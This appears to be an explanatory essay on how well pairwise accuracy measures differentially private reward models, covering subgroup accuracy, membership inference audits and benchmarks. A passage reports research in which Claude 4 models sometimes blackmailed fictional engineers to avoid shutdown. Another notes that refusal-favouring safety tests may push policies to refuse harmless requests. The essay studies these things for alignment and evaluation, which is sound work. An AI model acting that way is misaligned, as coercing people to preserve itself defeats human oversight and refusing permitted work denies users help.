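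HH-RLHF is also the source of Cho and Sun's 8,000 test pairs, and their main table gives a single accuracy for all of them. An accuracy of 59% could mean 59% on both kinds of pair, or 68% on one half and 50% on the other.

### People who disagree and groups that are small

A single reward model can't satisfy people who want opposite things. Suppose 70% of users want a short answer to a certain kind of question and 30% want a detailed one. Without information about the user, the reward model has to rank one style higher. If it favours short answers, it reaches 70% accuracy on these pairs, the highest possible, but its ranking is wrong for the other 30%. Cho and Sun train one reward model on one dataset and leave differences between user groups to future work.

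Research on classifiers suggests that privacy noise may add to this inequality. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported that DP-SGD lowered accuracy more for under-represented groups. Their private gender classifier, for example, had a wider accuracy gap between black and white faces than the ordinary version.

DP-SGD can have this effect in two ways. Clipping shortens the largest gradients, which often come from unusual examples that the model still gets wrong. DP-SGD also adds equally strong noise in every direction, however many examples provide a signal there. If a feature affects the preference in only 2% of the pairs, its total signal is about 50 times weaker than that of an otherwise similar feature that matters in all of them, but the noise is the same.

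Differential privacy also limits how much a reward model can learn from a single pair. Suppose models trained without a certain pair give its recorded choice an average probability of 10%. With record-level privacy at ε = 1, adding the pair to the training data can raise that average to at most 27%, apart from the tiny term δ. The model therefore has to learn mainly from patterns that many pairs share. This has little effect on people with common preferences, but the few examples that represent people with rare preferences may have too little influence for the model to learn from them.

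Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much ordinary reward models depend on seeing particular pairs. They trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of the other five. For each pair, they compared the average probability the models gave to the recorded choice when trained with that pair and when trained without it.

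In one of the two datasets, the reward models did substantially worse on held-out pairs from people with no more than secondary education. The models did much better once their training data included these people's choices. Education itself may not be the cause, since almost everyone in this group joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in English proficiency or topics.

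Private training might harm groups like this one most, because the reward models relied on memorizing the group's choices and differential privacy limits memorization. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test this, since they added no privacy noise. A developer could test it by training the same reward model with and without noise and comparing how much accuracy falls for each group.

Overall accuracy could easily hide a loss of accuracy in a small group. If a group supplies 5% of the test pairs and the model gets 45% of them right, an overall score of 59.4% means that it gets 60.2% of the remaining pairs right. If accuracy in the small group fell by ten points, the overall score would fall by only half a point.

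### Evidence that training was private

Good accuracy does not indicate that a reward model protects its training data. If a programming error left out the noise, accuracy would probably rise. The evidence for privacy is the mathematical proof, the privacy accounting, and a check that the code does what the proof assumes.

PrivDPO protects only the preference label. Jiang and colleagues show that it limits the change in an attacker's odds about which response someone preferred to a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts at 50% can become at most 73% certain. This limit holds if training uses each pair only once. A second pass doubles the total ε to 2 and raises the limit to 88%.

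An audit tests a finished model by attacking it. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* introduced a membership inference attack for preference pairs. The attacker compares how probable each response is under the trained policy and under the reference policy. If training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, the pair was probably in the training data. On questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the attack had an AUC of 93% against a Mistral-7B policy trained with DPO and 52% against one trained with PPO. Random guessing would give 50%.

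The PPO policy also had a higher average reward, so stronger privacy and better performance can go together. But the result doesn't show that its reward model is safe to publish, because the attack targeted the policy, and PPO uses the preference pairs only through the reward model. An attacker with access to the reward model could look for unusually large margins on suspected training pairs. Such an attack would rely on the fact that ordinary reward models predict most choices better after training on them, as Verhoeven and colleagues found.

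Yang and colleagues' experiment illustrates how poorly accuracy indicates leakage, since the helpfulness scores alone could not have identified the model that leaked most. They added artificial pairs to the DPO training data in which the chosen response withheld a made-up personal identifier and the rejected one disclosed it. The AUC of the membership attack fell from 80% to between 60% and 63%, while helpfulness accuracy stayed between 60% and 62%.

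Yang and colleagues' method trains a model to withhold identifiers and has no differential privacy guarantee. The attack sets contained at most 100 training pairs per run. The AUC didn't fall consistently across types of pair, so part of the overall drop may come from a change in the mix of pairs.

*Leaky Students* (2026) tested differential privacy directly, though not on preference data. In that study, a language model wrote responses and learned from another model's feedback on them, a form of distillation. Private training reduced the attack's success to near chance but also made the model improve less.

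A failed attack is weak evidence of privacy, because a better attack may succeed. If δ is negligible, differential privacy limits an attack's AUC on a single record to the probability that randomized response leaves a label unflipped at the same ε. At ε = 1, this limit is 73%. An AUC of 60% is therefore compatible with a guarantee of ε = 1, but it can also occur with no guarantee, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. An attacker may also identify a few records with near certainty even when the average over many records is low.

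A successful attack is more informative because it can disprove a claimed ε. Suppose an auditor trains many models, some with a certain record and some without it. The attack flags the record in 30% of the models trained on it and 5% of the others. The ratio is 6, but a claimed ε of 1 allows at most 2.7. With enough runs to rule out chance, the auditor could conclude that the true ε is at least 1.8 and that the proof, the accounting or the code contains a mistake.

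### From chat preferences to other behaviour

Held-out pairs from the training dataset are about the easiest test of whether a reward model has learned something general. A policy may later face very different situations, especially as an agent that uses tools and makes decisions over many steps.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure at Anthropic. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests where this would prevent a shutdown. Most of the training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had used ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat, but it was not enough for these tests.

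Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 artificial scenarios that closely resembled the tests. They kept only transcripts in which a language model judged that Claude had behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they selected transcripts by their scores from the preference model (a type of reward model) used in Anthropic's own RLHF, the results were even worse. They think this model was poorly calibrated for such situations. They don't report its pairwise accuracy, but the example shows how a reward model in regular use can give poor guidance on an unfamiliar task.

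Training on better responses, in which the model explained its ethical reasoning, reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. But training on scenarios close to the tests did not improve results on separate automated audits of Claude's behaviour, so a developer who relied on the original tests would have overestimated the improvement.

Training on material unlike the tests generalized better than training on similar scenarios. In one dataset, users faced ethical dilemmas and Claude gave them advice. Training on it reduced misbehaviour on the original tests as much as the similar scenarios did, with 28 times less data, and also improved results on a broader audit. Good behaviour can therefore carry over to new situations, but a developer has to test for this with material unlike the training data.

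These experiments did not use private training or compare reward models with different accuracies. They are relevant to private reward models because HH-RLHF also consists of chats, so high accuracy on its held-out pairs would be little evidence about how a policy behaves with access to someone's email or bank account.

### How much better tests can repair

Several of these gaps need more specific tests, and some already exist. One is the safety section of RewardBench 2, which has 450 prompts. Malik and colleagues wrote detailed criteria for each type of request and checked every example by hand, which makes the labels less dependent on annotators' tastes. Scoring safety separately reduces the problem of rare failures, because failures on dangerous requests are no longer hidden in an average over ordinary ones. But the section does not cover every kind of failure. The reward model with the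 best overall score got 96.7% on safety, yet it favoured a user's wrong answer in 31% of cases in Fein and colleagues' tests.

The safety section also appears to mainly test whether reward models favour refusals. Each prompt has one response that doesn't comply with the request and three that do, and only one of the four counts as correct. A reward model that always ranked refusals highest would score very well, but a policy trained with it might refuse harmless requests too.

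Another section of RewardBench 2 contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. If "red" gets a reward of 3, "green" gets 2 and the best wrong answer gets 1.5, the order is right, but the model fails the second condition because the gap of 0.5 is smaller than the spread of 1. This test detects arbitrary preferences that pairwise accuracy ignores, though only on 102 simple questions.

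Personalized RewardBench tests how well reward models handle differences between individuals, and the best model that Ma and colleagues tested got at most 76% in any subject area. The test identifies reward models that work for typical users but not for a given individual, but it doesn't show how to fix them. Ma and colleagues found that adding a user's raw history to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. User-level privacy makes the problem harder because one person's data can barely change the shared model. The model would have to receive information about that person's wishes when they use it.

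Reporting accuracy by group is the most direct way to see whether privacy noise harms some people more than others, but it needs enough pairs from each group. With 400 pairs from a group, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a developer could detect a ten-point loss but not a two-point one. Group accuracies still measure only agreement with each group's recorded choices, so they don't correct biases that the whole group shares.

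Developers can also report accuracy by how strongly people preferred the chosen response. Errors on strong preferences are more worrying than errors on near-ties, which matter little. In one of Verhoeven and colleagues' datasets, users' scores for each response showed how strong their preferences were. The reward models predicted stronger preferences much more accurately on the pairs they were trained on, but strength made little difference on held-out pairs except at the extremes. Many held-out errors may therefore involve clear preferences. A breakdown by strength would show these errors, which overall accuracy does not, though strongly held preferences can still be mistaken.

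A low pairwise accuracy score is useful even if a high one proves little. If a reward model can't predict new choices by the people whose labels it learned from, there is usually little reason to expect it to improve a policy for them. This is a good reason to use accuracy as a quick first check. The reason is weaker when the test labels are noisy or favor a known bias, because a model can then be marked wrong for scoring the better response higher. Before rejecting a private reward model for a low score, a developer should read a sample of the pairs it got wrong and check whether it should have matched those labels.
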